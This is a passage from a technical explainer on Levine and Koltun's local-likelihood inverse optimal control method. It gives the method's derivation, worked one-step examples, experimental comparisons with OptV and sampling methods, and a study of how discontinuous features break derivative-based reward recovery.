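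*Structured Jacobian Construction for Motion Optimization with High-Order Time Derivatives* (2026) applies the same conditions to bodies with many joints. Its features can include jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, so it needs the derivatives of jerk with respect to the joint angles. In continuous time, a method can instead differentiate the value function, the best total obtainable from each state. *Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems* (Jabbari Asl and Uchibe, 2025) uses the fact that the optimal action depends on the slope of this function. The method fits a value function built from smooth basis functions to the expert's actions, then works out the cost of each state from it.

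The slope of the reward is zero at the bottom of a valley as well as at a peak, so Levine and Koltun's local likelihood method also uses the second derivatives to tell them apart.

### Deriving the local likelihood

Levine and Koltun start from the maximum entropy model. They assume deterministic dynamics and a fixed number of steps, so the starting state and the actions determine the whole trajectory. Let u be the list of all demonstrated actions, d numbers in total, and r(u) the total reward they earn. The model gives

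P(u) = exp(r(u)) / ∫ exp(r(ũ)) dũ,

where the integral, the partition function, runs over every possible list of actions ũ. Computing it by working backwards over a grid of states takes time that grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. *Diversity in Action* (2020), which extends Levine and Koltun's method to several interacting agents, lists other ways round the integral. One is to estimate it from sampled trajectories, and another is to solve a full reinforcement learning problem after every change of reward.

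Levine and Koltun instead replace the total reward near the demonstration with a quadratic function. Let δ = ũ − u be a change to the demonstrated actions. The second-order Taylor expansion is

r(ũ) ≈ r(u) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The gradient g lists the slope of the total reward with respect to each action. The Hessian H lists the curvatures, including how a change in one action alters the slope for another. Substituting the expansion puts a factor exp(r(u)) in the denominator, where it cancels the numerator:

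P(u) ≈ 1 / ∫ exp(gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ) dδ.

Completing the square turns the exponent into

½ (δ + H⁻¹g)ᵀ H (δ + H⁻¹g) − ½ gᵀH⁻¹g.

The second part does not depend on δ and comes out of the integral. The first part describes a Gaussian bell with its centre at δ = −H⁻¹g, the top of the quadratic hill. If the reward curves downwards in every direction, so that −H is positive definite, the area under the bell is (2π)^(d/2) |−H|^(−1/2), where the bars denote a determinant. Taking logarithms gives the approximate log likelihood,

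L = ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π.

This is a Laplace approximation, which replaces a distribution near a point with a Gaussian that has the same slope and curvature there. The Gaussian describes the probability of action sequences, while the reward can have any smooth shape.

The first term is minus half the squared distance from the demonstration to the estimated peak, measured in standard deviations of the Gaussian, so it is zero if the demonstration sits exactly on a peak and negative otherwise. The second term grows as the peak gets sharper, and the third is constant. A reward therefore makes the demonstration likely if its slope there is small and it falls steeply in every direction.

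The local approximation no longer contains r(u) or the feature values. In the exact model, the probability of the demonstration depends on the rewards of all other trajectories through the partition function. The local method doesn't evaluate those trajectories. It estimates their rewards from the slope and curvature of the reward at the demonstration, so it needs features with useful derivatives.

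For a linear reward, g and H are both linear in the weights, so L is concave in the weights wherever −H is positive definite. Any local maximum an optimiser finds in that region is therefore the highest there, an advantage the approximation shares with the exact model.

### Which trajectories count as alternatives

The approximation also allows the method to learn from demonstrations that are only locally optimal, meaning that no small change to the actions would improve them. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a needlessly long route. The exact model would include the shorter route in the partition function, which lowers the probability of the demonstration under the driver's true reward. The local likelihood covers only small changes to the demonstrated actions, so the shorter route has no effect. However, the method loses information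 when a driver does choose the best route, because it doesn't use the driver's rejection of the other routes as evidence about the reward.

A Laplace approximation usually expands around the most probable point rather than the demonstration. *Moment Matching, GANs, and all that*, a chapter of a draft textbook on control and reinforcement learning, describes this version for IRL. A planner finds the most probable point, which is the best trajectory under the current reward. The slope there is zero, so the partition function has no slope term, but the planner has to run again whenever the weights change. Expanding around the demonstration avoids the planner. With linear dynamics and a quadratic reward, the Taylor expansion has no error, so both versions are exact.

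### A one-step example

Suppose an agent starts at 0 and takes a single action u, which moves it to x = u. Its reward is w f(x) − u²/2, where f is a Gaussian feature with centre 1 and width 1. The first term rewards ending near 1, and the second penalises larger actions. The demonstrated action is 0.5, and the task is to find w.

At x = 0.5, the bump has value 0.882, slope 0.441 and curvature −0.662. The slope and curvature of the total reward are therefore

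g = 0.441w − 0.5 and H = −0.662w − 1.

The slope is zero at w = 1.13. A method that used only the zero-slope condition would stop there. The local likelihood continues to rise:

| w | Slope g | Sharpness −H | Slope term | Sharpness term | Log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 1.00 | −0.125 | 0 | −1.044 |
| 1.13 | 0 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.280 | −0.639 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 2.32 | −0.031 | 0.422 | −0.529 |
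| 3.33 | 0.97 | 3.21 | −0.147 | 0.582 | −0.483 |
| 6 | 2.15 | 4.97 | −0.464 | 0.802 | −0.581 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 7.62 | −1.005 | 1.015 | −0.908 |

The maximum is at w = 3.33, almost three times the zero-slope weight of 1.13. Near w = 1.13, the slope term is close to its maximum, so a small increase in w barely lowers it. The sharpness term rises by 0.19 per unit of w, so the total rises too. The two effects balance only when the slope is considerable. At w = 3.33, the reward peaks at an action of 0.76, and the demonstrated 0.5 counts as a slightly timid action by an agent with some randomness.

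The exact model goes further in the same direction, so this is not a flaw in the approximation. The exact model chooses the weight at which the feature's expected value equals its demonstrated value, 0.88. At w = 1.13, the agent's actions vary so widely that the expected value is only 0.67. A larger weight keeps the agent closer to the bump, and the expected value reaches 0.88 at a weight of about 5.0. In this example, the local method makes about 57 per cent of the exact model's correction to the zero-slope answer.

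The likelihood has a maximum here because the weight on effort is fixed. If the method also learned that weight, it could keep the ratio of the two weights at 1.13 and scale both up without limit. The slope would stay at zero while the peak grew sharper, so the likelihood would have no maximum. Using several slightly different demonstrations also prevents this, because no single peak can match all of them exactly. A penalty on large weights has the same effect.

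### Longer trajectories

With more than one step, an action also affects every later state. Braking now changes the car's position for the rest of the drive. Let A_t be the matrix of derivatives of the state x_t with respect to the previous state, and B_t the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the action u_t. The effect of an early action on a late state is a product of these matrices, one for each step in between. (The formula for these effects in the published paper has an indexing error, which Levine and Koltun correct on their project page.)

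The gradient does not require every product separately. Working backwards from the last step, define

s_t = ∂r/∂x_t + A_{t+1}ᵀ s_{t+1},

with s equal to zero after the end. This adds the direct effect of a state on the reward to its effect through all later states. The slope for each action is then

g_t = ∂r/∂u_t + B_tᵀ s_t.

The reward derivatives ∂r/∂x_t and ∂r/∂u_t are weighted sums of the features' derivatives at the demonstrated states and actions. The features' derivatives do not depend on the weights, so a program computes them once and reuses them whenever the weights change. If a feature's derivative has no convenient formula, the program can change the state slightly and measure how much the feature changes.

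The Hessian has three parts. The first is the curvature of the reward in the actions. The second is its curvature in the states, carried back to the actions through the A and B matrices. The third comes from the curvature of the dynamics; for example, the same turn of the wheel has more effect at a higher speed. Levine and Koltun drop the third part in their fast version, which treats the dynamics as linear near the demonstration. They report similar results with and without it.

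Linearising the dynamics makes the computation faster. A ten-second drive with ten decisions a second and two controls has 200 action values, so H is a 200 × 200 matrix. Solving H⁻¹g directly takes time proportional to the cube of that size, so a drive twice as long takes eight times the computation. With linearised dynamics, a backward pass gives the same answer by handling one step at a time. Park and Levine, in *Inverse Optimal Control for Humanoid Locomotion*, write this pass in the standard form for linear-quadratic control. At each step, they compute the slope and curvature of all the remaining reward as a function of the current action. These give the log probability of that action, and L is the sum of the log probabilities over all steps. The matrices at each step are only as large as one state and one action, so doubling the length of the drive only doubles the computation.

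A two-step version of the example shows that the backward pass gives the same result as the full matrix −H. The agent moves by u1 and then by u2, is penalized for the effort of each, and receives w f(x) only at its final position. With w = 1 and both actions equal to 0.25, the agent again ends at 0.5. Each diagonal entry of −H is 1.662 and each off-diagonal entry is 0.662, because both actions move the same final position. The determinant is 2.324. The backward pass finds a sharpness of 1.662 for the second action and then 1.398 for the first, which is lower because the second action can partly compensate for a change in the first. The product of the two sharpness values is also 2.324, and the slope terms from the two calculations match.

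Quadratic features are particularly convenient in these calculations because their second derivatives are constant. For a simulated runner, Park and Levine penalise half the squared torque at each joint, whose first derivative is the torque and whose second derivative is 1. For the position of each foot, they use a pair of features, x and x². A weighted sum of the two is a parabola, and the ratio of the weights determines where it peaks, so the method can learn a target position, whereas the centre of a Gaussian would have to be chosen in advance.

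### When the reward curves the wrong way

The formula for L fails if the reward curves upwards at the demonstration in some direction, because the quadratic approximation then rises without limit in that direction and the integral is infinite. In the one-step example, −H is 1 + 0.662w, which is negative for any weight below −1.51. Checking that the determinant of −H is positive is not enough, because if the reward curves upwards along two directions, the two negative signs cancel. The formula then returns an ordinary-looking number even for a demonstration at a local minimum of the reward.

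The best-fitting weights will make −H positive definite at every demonstration, but with dozens of features, most starting weights don't. Levine and Koltun therefore add a temporary feature, −½|ũ − u|² around each demonstration, which has zero gradient and a Hessian of −I there. They double its weight until −H is positive definite for all the demonstrations. If the one-step example starts at w = −4, −H is −1.65. A weight of 1 on the temporary feature raises it to −0.65, which is still too low, and a weight of 2 raises it to 0.35.

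The hill is not part of the expert's reward, so its weight θ has to return to zero. If θ falls too quickly, −H becomes nearly singular and the calculation becomes unstable. Levine and Koltun therefore lower θ over several rounds of optimisation, using an augmented Lagrangian, a standard technique for imposing a condition gradually. In each round, they add −½μθ² + λθ to the objective. After the round, they reduce λ by μθ, and they multiply μ by ten if θ has not fallen.

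The curvature condition also affects where a designer can usefully place a Gaussian feature. Suppose the Gaussian in the one-step example were centred at 3.5, three widths from the demonstrated position. Its slope there is 0.033, so the total slope would be zero at a weight of 15. But the Gaussian curves upwards at that distance, and at that weight −H is −0.33, so the demonstration would be at a local minimum of the reward. The likelihood is highest at a weight of about −69, which puts a large penalty on the goal. The exact model also makes the weight negative, because the demonstration scored 0.011 on this feature, while an agent that cared only about effort would average 0.033. The demonstrator therefore appears to be avoiding the goal.

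A wider bump removes the problem. With a width of 3, the demonstration is one width from the centre, where the bump has no curvature along the line to the centre. The sharpness term then stays constant, and the likelihood is highest at the zero-slope weight of 2.47.

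## How well did derivative-based recovery work in tests?

Levine and Koltun tested the local likelihood method, which fits weights using the slope and curvature of the reward at the demonstrations, in three simulations: a point moving across a plane, a robot arm, and a car in traffic. They had written the true reward for the point and the arm, so they could measure how much true reward an agent would lose by acting on the learned reward.

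Both of these tasks used the reward with one Gaussian peak and four pits, plus a penalty on large actions. The learner received the grid of 25 Gaussians and the squared action as features. After fitting, Levine and Koltun drew 32 random starting states that were not in the training data. From each, they found the best path under the learned reward and the best path under the true reward, then scored both with the true reward. The reward loss is how much less the first path scored than the second. It is zero if both rewards lead to the same paths, even if the learned reward's values are wrong.

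Levine and Koltun made all the test paths globally optimal by first solving a coarse version of the task on a grid, then refining each path with continuous optimisation. This is a demanding test for a method that examines only the neighbourhood of the demonstrations, because a false peak in the learned reward anywhere on the plane can divert the planned path.

The tests compared a linear and a nonlinear version of the method with two existing methods. The linear version learns one weight per feature, and the nonlinear version uses a Gaussian process to learn a nonlinear function of the features. The existing methods were the maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues, which needed a grid of states and actions, and OptV, which learns the long-run value of each state and derives the reward from it.

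### Locally optimal demonstrations

On the plane, Levine and Koltun gave each method increasing numbers of demonstrations. Some demonstrations were globally optimal. They made the others by starting from random actions and improving them until no small change helped. They repeated each test eight times with new starting states.

Both versions of the local method converged to the correct policy. The linear version needed fewer demonstrations, because the 25 Gaussians could represent the true reward well. The maximum entropy method did not converge to the correct policy from locally optimal demonstrations, however many it received.

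A simplified case shows why more data did not help. Suppose an agent can either go round a pit to the peak or stop short of the pit, and going round earns 2 more units of reward. The exact model makes going round e² (about 7.4) times as likely as stopping. If half the demonstrations stop short, the fitted reward must give the two paths equal reward. More demonstrations in the same proportions only narrow the estimate around this wrong answer. The local method compares each path with its close neighbours, so the true reward can fit both kinds of demonstration.

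However, the demonstrations suited the local method unusually well. The method assumes that each demonstration sits at a local peak of the true reward, and an optimiser had placed them there, whereas human demonstrations are noisier.

### Longer arms and simpler features

Each extra link adds two dimensions to the arm's state. Levine and Koltun could not run the maximum entropy method with more than two links, because its grid became too large. OptV's processing time grew exponentially because it used a grid of actions. If each joint has five torque levels, two joints have 25 combinations and four have 625. The local method's processing time grew much more slowly, and the quality of its learned rewards stayed about the same.

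The longer arms made the dynamics harder but left the same 26 weights to learn. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the method can recover a reward that itself depends on many quantities.

Levine and Koltun also replaced the Gaussian grid on the two-link arm with the hand's two coordinates. Only the nonlinear version could then learn the reward. The coordinates contained all the information about position that the reward needed, but a weighted sum of them is a tilted plane, which cannot have a peak in the middle. The nonlinear version's Gaussian process could turn the coordinates into a peak and pits. The nonlinear version can thus work with cruder features, but it needs more demonstrations than the linear version when good features are available.

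### Why OptV generalised badly

In *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, Dvijotham and Todorov (2010) designed OptV to avoid repeated planning, as Levine and Koltun's method does. They assume that the system has passive dynamics, meaning a probability p(x'|x) of each next state x' when nobody controls it, and that the controller incurs a cost for changing those probabilities. If v(x) is the lowest expected total cost from state x onwards, the best controller moves to x' with probability proportional to p(x'|x) exp(−v(x')).

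The expert's choices therefore reveal differences in v. Suppose three next states are equally likely without control, and the expert moves to them 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time. The remaining cost v is then 1.25 higher at the second state than at the first, and 1.95 higher at the third. OptV fits v to many such choices. In a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal, the cost of being in a state then follows from

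q(x) = v(x) + log Σ p(x'|x) exp(−v(x')),

where the sum runs over next states. No planning is necessary, but the designer has to supply features of v instead of features of the reward.

Value features are harder to choose than reward features, because v depends on everything that lies ahead. Two streets with the same speed limit and number of lanes have the same reward features, but a taxi driver going to the airport values the street that leads there more highly. On the way home, the driver may value the other street more. Levine and Koltun argue that good value features are difficult to construct and do not carry over from one domain to another. In their tests, OptV had trouble extending the reward to states not visited in the demonstrations, and the extra dimensions of the two-link arm made this worse.

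OptV's formula suggests one way this can happen. For continuous states, Dvijotham and Todorov built v from Gaussians divided by their sum and started the centres where the recorded states clustered, which gives v the most detail where the expert went. Far from all the centres, one normalised Gaussian usually dominates, so v is almost constant. Where v is constant, the formula's two terms cancel and the recovered cost is zero, whatever the true cost is.

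With plentiful data, OptV performed well. Dvijotham and Todorov used it to balance a simulated pendulum, giving it the exact transition probabilities of the best controller. OptV's policy had an average cost of 13.06, against 41.15 for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. On a second pendulum task, with 12,000 recorded transitions, ten Gaussians were enough to recover v quite accurately once the algorithm had adjusted their positions and shapes. Levine and Koltun instead tested how well methods generalised from a few paths, and they gave their own method reward features that suited the true reward. They did give OptV the true weight on the action penalty, which it cannot learn.

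Dvijotham and Todorov accepted that cost features are generally easier to design, but replied that other methods also need value features to plan during learning. This objection does not apply to the local method, which does no planning until someone uses the learned reward, though the difficulty returns at that stage. Byravan, Monfort and colleagues (2015) point out in *Graph-Based Inverse Optimal Control for Robot Manipulation* that local methods rely on good reference trajectories, which may not be available in a new situation.

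### Human driving in a simulator

Levine and Koltun's driving test used human demonstrations, so there was no true reward to compare with. The drivers controlled the accelerator, brakes and steering of a simulated car. The nonlinear version learned from sixteen 13-second examples, in three styles: aggressive (cutting in front of other cars), evasive (driving fast but keeping clear of them) and tailgating. The features were speed, deviation from the lane centres, and Gaussians around the other cars.

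Levine and Koltun then compared paths planned with the learned rewards against human drives held out of training. Each planned path started in the same state as the human drive it was compared with. In the table, "close" means within two car lengths.

| Style | Driver | Average speed (km/h) | Time close behind a car (s) | Time close in front of a car (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
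| | Human | 158.2 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| | Human | 149.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Tailgater | Learned | 97.5 | 111.0 | 0.0 |
| | Human | 115.3 | 99.5 | 7.0 |

The times are probably totals over several drives, since each training example lasted only 13 seconds. The learned rewards clearly separate the three styles, and the learned aggressive and evasive drivers match the human speeds to within 1 km/h. But the learned evasive driver spends 60 per cent more time close behind other cars than the human did, and the learned tailgater drives 15 per cent slower than the human one.

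The difference may arise because the learned tailgater settles behind a slow car and stays there, while the human may have overtaken now and then to follow a faster one. The other figures fit this explanation, since the learned driver spends more time behind other cars than the human does and none close in front of them. Levine and Koltun did not investigate the difference, and describe the learned and human statistics as similar.

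The table reports speed and position relative to other cars, which the features also measure. A learned driver that weaved within its lane or braked harshly could have scored just as well. There was also no rival method to compare with, because grid-based methods could not handle the simulator's continuous controls.

### A running humanoid

In 2013, Park and Levine applied the linear method to a much larger system, a simulated humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom. They recorded the joint angles of a person running. Motion capture does not record torques, so they made the simulated body follow the recorded angles and used the torques this required as the demonstrated actions. The learned penalties on torque may therefore partly reflect the tracking procedure rather than the runner.

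Nearly all the features were linear or quadratic:

| Part of the reward | What the features measure | How the designers set the target |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Squared torque at each joint | Zero |
| Pelvis | Squared deviation in forward speed, height and sideways position | Average over the recorded run |
| Posture | Squared deviation of each joint angle | Upright stance, with the knees bent by 0.5 radians |
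| Feet | Position and squared position, forwards and upwards | None; the weights determine it |
| Arms | Squared deviation of shoulders and elbows | Recorded pose at each moment |

Running is periodic, so Park and Levine divided the gait cycle into four equal phases and learned separate foot targets for each. Each foot has a pair of features in each of two directions, which makes 8 features per phase and 32 in all. Many of the learned targets are several metres above the ground, so they act as a pull in a certain direction rather than as positions for the feet to reach. In three of the sixteen pairs, all for foot height, the squared term has the opposite sign to those in the other pairs, so the pair pushes the foot away from a point.

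Starting from a standing motion, a planner using the learned reward produced a run with a speed and stride length similar to the person's. A simpler hand-written reward for balance, forward speed and low torque produced an unstable tumble. Park and Levine suggest that the learned reward both describes the goal of running and helps a local planner avoid poor solutions.

Park and Levine then tested the learned reward in two situations absent from the recording. In the first, a sideways force of 5,000 newtons struck the runner for a tenth of a second, enough to change the sideways speed of a 70-kilogram body by about 7 metres per second. With the learned reward, the runner took a large sideways step and recovered. With a baseline reward that penalised squared deviation from the recorded motion, the runner slid sideways while holding the recorded poses, using very large torques to stay balanced.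 In the second, the runner ran on rough ground, and both rewards worked reasonably well.

The baseline illustrates Park and Levine's warning about features. Deviation from the recorded pose could itself be a reward feature, but they considered it a poor one because it would not help the runner cope with new situations. The likelihood does not reveal this problem, because at the demonstration the squared deviation and its slope are both zero, while its curvature makes a sharp peak in the reward, which the local method favours. A designer has to recognise the problem and leave the feature out.

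Park and Levine made an exception for the arms, whose motion does not need to change much in a new situation. The arm feature received a weight of 2,180, about three times the next largest in the reward. They found that this feature did not harm generalisation, but they could judge this only from the push and the rough ground. They compared the motions by eye, reported no error figures, and called for further experiments to determine how far the reward generalises and how much better it is than tracking.

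Tracking has remained useful in humanoid running, though the reference motion is now prepared more carefully. In *Chasing Autonomy* (2026), for example, an optimiser adapts human motion to the robot's dynamics, and the robot then learns to follow it through reinforcement learning. The robot followed these adapted references more accurately than references made by only transferring the human's joint positions. This comparison measures how closely the robot tracks a given motion, so it doesn't resolve Park and Levine's objection about new situations.

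### Later tests on recorded traffic

*Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) compares the local method with three others on real vehicles at roundabouts. The training data covered 80 cars driving freely and 150 pairs of cars in which one was merging. The paper's own method estimates the partition function from a set of plausible trajectories generated once, before training. Another method uses only the best trajectory under the current reward, and guided cost learning replaces the hand-built features with a neural network. The table gives the average prediction error in metres.

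| Method | Free driving | Free driving, new roads | Merging | Merging, new roads | Training time, free / merging (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled trajectories | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 | 6 / 5 |
| Local likelihood | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 60 / 90 |
| Best trajectory only | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1,800 / 1,260 |
| Guided cost learning | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 | 40 / 30 |

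The local method was nearly as accurate as the sampling method for free driving on familiar roads, but its error was about twice as large for merging. Calculating the derivatives also made it 10 to 18 times slower to train. The neural network did far worse than either, which Wu and colleagues attribute partly to the small amount of data.

In the tests, the local method was also sensitive to noise and to the choice of features, and it had numerical problems with the Hessian. The two features for merging may have contributed, because both can have kinks, where second derivatives do not exist. One contains the smallest predicted distance between the cars, and the other also contains an absolute value. The sampling method uses only the features' values, so kinks do not affect it.

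*Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) reports poor results for the local method on two large motorway datasets and attributes them to the inaccuracy of the Laplace approximation when the cost function is complex. One of the datasets has no recorded controls, so the researchers had to infer steering and acceleration from each car's path, and the local method has to take its derivatives at those inferred actions.

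Papers from 2025 and 2026 describe the method as part of the field's history more often than they use it in experiments. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) credits it with extending maximum entropy IRL to continuous problems and human driving. Mehrdad and colleagues cite it as a way to approximate the partition function, but compare their algorithm only with two sampling methods. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) uses Wu and colleagues' sampling method, trained on 819 vehicles, as its learned baseline. The features are still hand-built: deviation from a desired speed, acceleration, jerk and predicted distances to other cars.

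## What happens when a feature is discontinuous?

The local likelihood method needs features that have derivatives with respect to states and actions. At the end of their 2012 paper, Levine and Koltun allow finite differences where a derivative has no convenient formula, but call discontinuous features "poorly suited" to the method. None of their experiments uses such a feature, so they did not measure the effect of a discontinuity. The one-step example is simple enough that we can calculate it.

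In that example, an agent at 0 takes one action u and pays u²/2 for the effort, and the demonstrated action is 0.5. Suppose the feature is now a step, equal to 1 when u is at least 0.4 and 0 otherwise. At 0.5 the step is flat, so its slope and curvature are both zero, and the weight w drops out of the derivatives of the total reward:

g = −0.5 and H = −1, for every w.

The local log likelihood is therefore −1.044 for every weight w. An optimiser that starts at w = 0 stays there, and a penalty on large weights moves any other starting value back to 0. We cannot tell from the output whether the agent really is indifferent to the threshold.

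The exact maximum entropy model does respond to the demonstration. An agent that cares only about effort reaches 0.4 about 34 per cent of the time, so an agent that does reach it provides some evidence of a preference. The exact log likelihood is

w − 1.044 − log(0.655 + 0.345 e^w),

which rises from −1.044 at w = 0 to −0.51 at w = 1 and −0.21 at w = 2, and levels off near 0.02. It has no maximum, because the only demonstration has the feature. If nine demonstrations out of ten passed the threshold, the exact model would choose w = 2.84, the weight at which the agent passes it 90 per cent of the time. The local likelihood would still be flat. The evidence about w lies in the lower reward on the other side of the threshold, and the local method never evaluates the reward there.

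Better demonstrations make the problem worse. For any w above 0.08, the best action under the step reward is exactly 0.4, because going farther takes more effort and adds no reward. A perfect expert therefore stops at the threshold, where the derivative does not exist. Just beyond the threshold, the total slope is −0.4 for every weight, so no weight can satisfy the zero-slope condition there either. This resembles the driver who holds the car at a speed limit. A designer who knows where the threshold is could treat it as a constraint instead of a feature, but this works only if the expert never crosses it.

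### Finite differences

A program can estimate a slope by evaluating the feature a distance h on either side of the demonstration:

slope ≈ [f(u + h) − f(u − h)] / 2h,
curvature ≈ [f(u + h) − 2f(u) + f(u − h)] / h².

The table applies both formulas at u = 0.5, to the step and to the Gaussian feature from the original example.

| h | Gaussian slope | Gaussian curvature | Step slope | Step curvature |
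|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.441 | −0.662 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.433 | −0.657 | 2.5 | −25 |
| 0.4 | 0.410 | −0.644 | 1.25 | −6.25 |

For the Gaussian, the estimates converge to the true values of 0.441 and −0.662 as h shrinks. For the step, they are zero when h is at most 0.1, the distance to the threshold, and depend entirely on h when it is larger.

With h = 0.2 the local likelihood at least has a maximum, at a weight of about 4, but this weight doesn't measure the agent's preference. The maximum is also at about 4 with h = 0.4, and moving the demonstration hardly changes it as long as one of the two test points crosses the threshold. When one does, the squared slope divided by the size of the curvature is always ¼, and that ratio largely determines where the maximum is.

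A demonstration just below the threshold causes a different problem, because it limits how large the weight can be. The method needs −H to be positive at every demonstration. At u = 0.3 and h = 0.2, the estimated curvature is +25, so −H is 1 − 25w, which is positive only when the weight w is below 0.04. If one demonstration in ten were like this, the weight would have to stay below 0.04, whereas the exact model would give 2.84.

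### Jumps and kinks

A feature has a jump where its value changes abruptly, and a kink where its value is continuous but its slope changes abruptly. A penalty based on the time until two walkers collide can have a jump. If a slight turn by one walker takes them off a collision course, there is no collision time and the penalty drops to zero. The distance to the nearest object has a kink halfway between two objects, where the nearest one changes and the distance stops growing and starts to shrink.

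A reward that peaks at a kink draws experts to the kink, where the derivative does not exist. Away from the kink, the derivatives exist and are correct. Neu and Szepesvári could ignore the kinks in their problem because weights picked at random almost never land on one, but experts do not pick their states at random.

Suppose an agent stands midway between two walls, each 1 metre away, and the feature is the distance to the nearer wall, 1 − |x|. The effort penalty is again u²/2, and the demonstrated action is 0.05, which keeps the agent within 5 centimetres of the middle. The feature has slope −1 and no curvature there, so g = −w − 0.05 and H = −1. The local likelihood is highest at w = −0.05, which would make the agent almost indifferent to the walls. The exact model gives a weight of about 20, at which the agent's average distance from the middle is 5 centimetres. The reward falls steeply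 on both sides of the middle, but the feature's slope changes only at the middle itself, and the Hessian 5 centimetres away does not include that change.

Control theorists often replace the missing slope at a kink with the whole range of slopes between its two sides. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to build test problems whose value functions have kinks. The zero-slope condition then works at kinks too, since a kink can be a peak if its range includes zero. Midway between the walls, the range runs from −w to w, which includes zero for every positive weight w. This confirms that the middle is the best place, but it doesn't determine the size of the weight.

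Distances between solid bodies can combine both problems. If a box hovers level above a table, tilting it very slightly one way puts the closest point on one edge of the box, and tilting it the other way puts it on the opposite edge. The distance therefore has a kink when the box is level, and a feature that uses the closest point's location has a jump. *Novel Algorithms for Smoothly Differentiable and Efficiently Vectorizable Contact Manifold Construction*, a 2026 paper on collision detection, points out that such parallel faces are very common in simulations, because objects often come to rest on them. Corners cause the opposite problem. According to *Robust Differentiable Collision Detection for General Objects* (2025), a closest point on a corner has zero derivatives, because the same corner stays closest when the object moves slightly.

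### Replacing the jump with a sigmoid

A designer can replace the step with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve:

f(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u − 0.4)/l)).

The scale l sets how gradually the curve rises. The table gives the sigmoid's value and derivatives at the demonstrated action. It also gives the weight that maximises the local likelihood and the weight from the exact model for the same sigmoid.

| Scale l | Value at 0.5 | Slope | Curvature | Weight, local method | Weight, exact model |
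|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 1.97 | −9.1 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.11 | −34 | 28 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.005 | −0.45 | 22,000 | 250 |
| Step | 1 | 0 | 0 | Undetermined | Grows without limit |

The two methods agree best at l = 0.1, where the scale equals the distance from the demonstration to the threshold. With sharper sigmoids, the local method overshoots badly. At l = 0.01 the slope has almost vanished and only a slight curvature remains, but a weight of 22,000 amplifies that curvature into a peak about 0.01 wide, with the demonstration near its top. The actual reward is a plateau that extends far to the right, which the quadratic approximation cannot represent.

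The exact weights also grow as the sigmoid sharpens, since a single demonstration above a true step supports any large weight. Several demonstrations on both sides of the threshold would stop this growth in the exact model. In the local method, they cause the same problem that finite differences had, because a sigmoid curves upwards below its threshold. A demonstration at 0.3 limits the weight to less than 0.11 when l = 0.1, but when l = 0.5 the limit is about 10, which is harmless here.

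A wide sigmoid is therefore easier to fit, but it describes a different preference. With l = 0.1 and w = 2.3, the best action is 0.74 instead of the 0.4 it would be under the step, because the sigmoid keeps rising well beyond 0.4. A planner could return to the original step after the fit, but the weight was fitted to the smoothed feature and may not suit the step.

### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing blurs a feature by adding noise to its input and averaging the results. In the notation of Le Lidec, Schramm and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Randomized Smoothing for Optimal Control of Nonsmooth Dynamical Systems*, the smoothed feature is

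f_ε(u) = E[f(u + εz)],

where z is random noise and ε is its scale. With normally distributed noise and ε = 0.1, the smoothed step at 0.5 is the probability that the noisy action still passes 0.4, which is 0.84. Its slope there is 2.42 and its curvature is −24.2. As ε shrinks, the smoothed feature approaches the original one, and becomes steeper near the threshold and flatter elsewhere. At ε = 0.01 the slope at the demonstration is practically zero, so this method forces the same compromise as the sigmoid.

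The smoothed derivatives have exact formulas for a single threshold, but a program has to estimate them from samples when the feature exists only as code. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) uses a step to show why differentiating the feature at each noisy point and averaging the results fails. The step's derivative is zero at every sampled point, so the average is zero too, however many samples there are. Because the sampled derivatives are all identical, their spread doesn't reveal the error.

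The program should average function values instead:

slope ≈ average of [f(u + εz) − f(u)] z / ε.

This estimate is right on average even if the feature has jumps, but it is noisy. In the example, only the 16 per cent of samples that fall below the threshold contribute to it. With ten samples, the estimated slope is 2.4 with a standard error of 1.9, and about one time in six no sample falls below the threshold and the estimate is zero. The curvature estimated from the same samples is −24 with a standard error of 27. Using a thousand samples cuts both standard errors to a tenth but takes a hundred times the computation.

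Replacing the step with a very steep sigmoid and averaging its derivatives does not solve the problem. The average is unbiased in theory, but nearly all of it comes from the rare samples that land on the steep part. If the sigmoid's scale is 0.001 and the noise scale is 0.1, about 2.4 per cent of samples fall within 0.005 of the threshold. With ten samples, there is a 78 per cent chance that none falls in that strip, and then they all give a slope near zero. Suh and colleagues use the term empirical bias for this problem, where an estimate from a limited number of samples looks precise but is usually wrong.

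Noise smoothing also changes what the reward means. A reward averaged over noise describes an expert who cannot control the action exactly and so keeps a margin beyond the threshold. It may be more accurate than the original step for a driver who brakes early because braking is imprecise, but it is less accurate for an expert who aims exactly for the threshold.

### Learning where the threshold is

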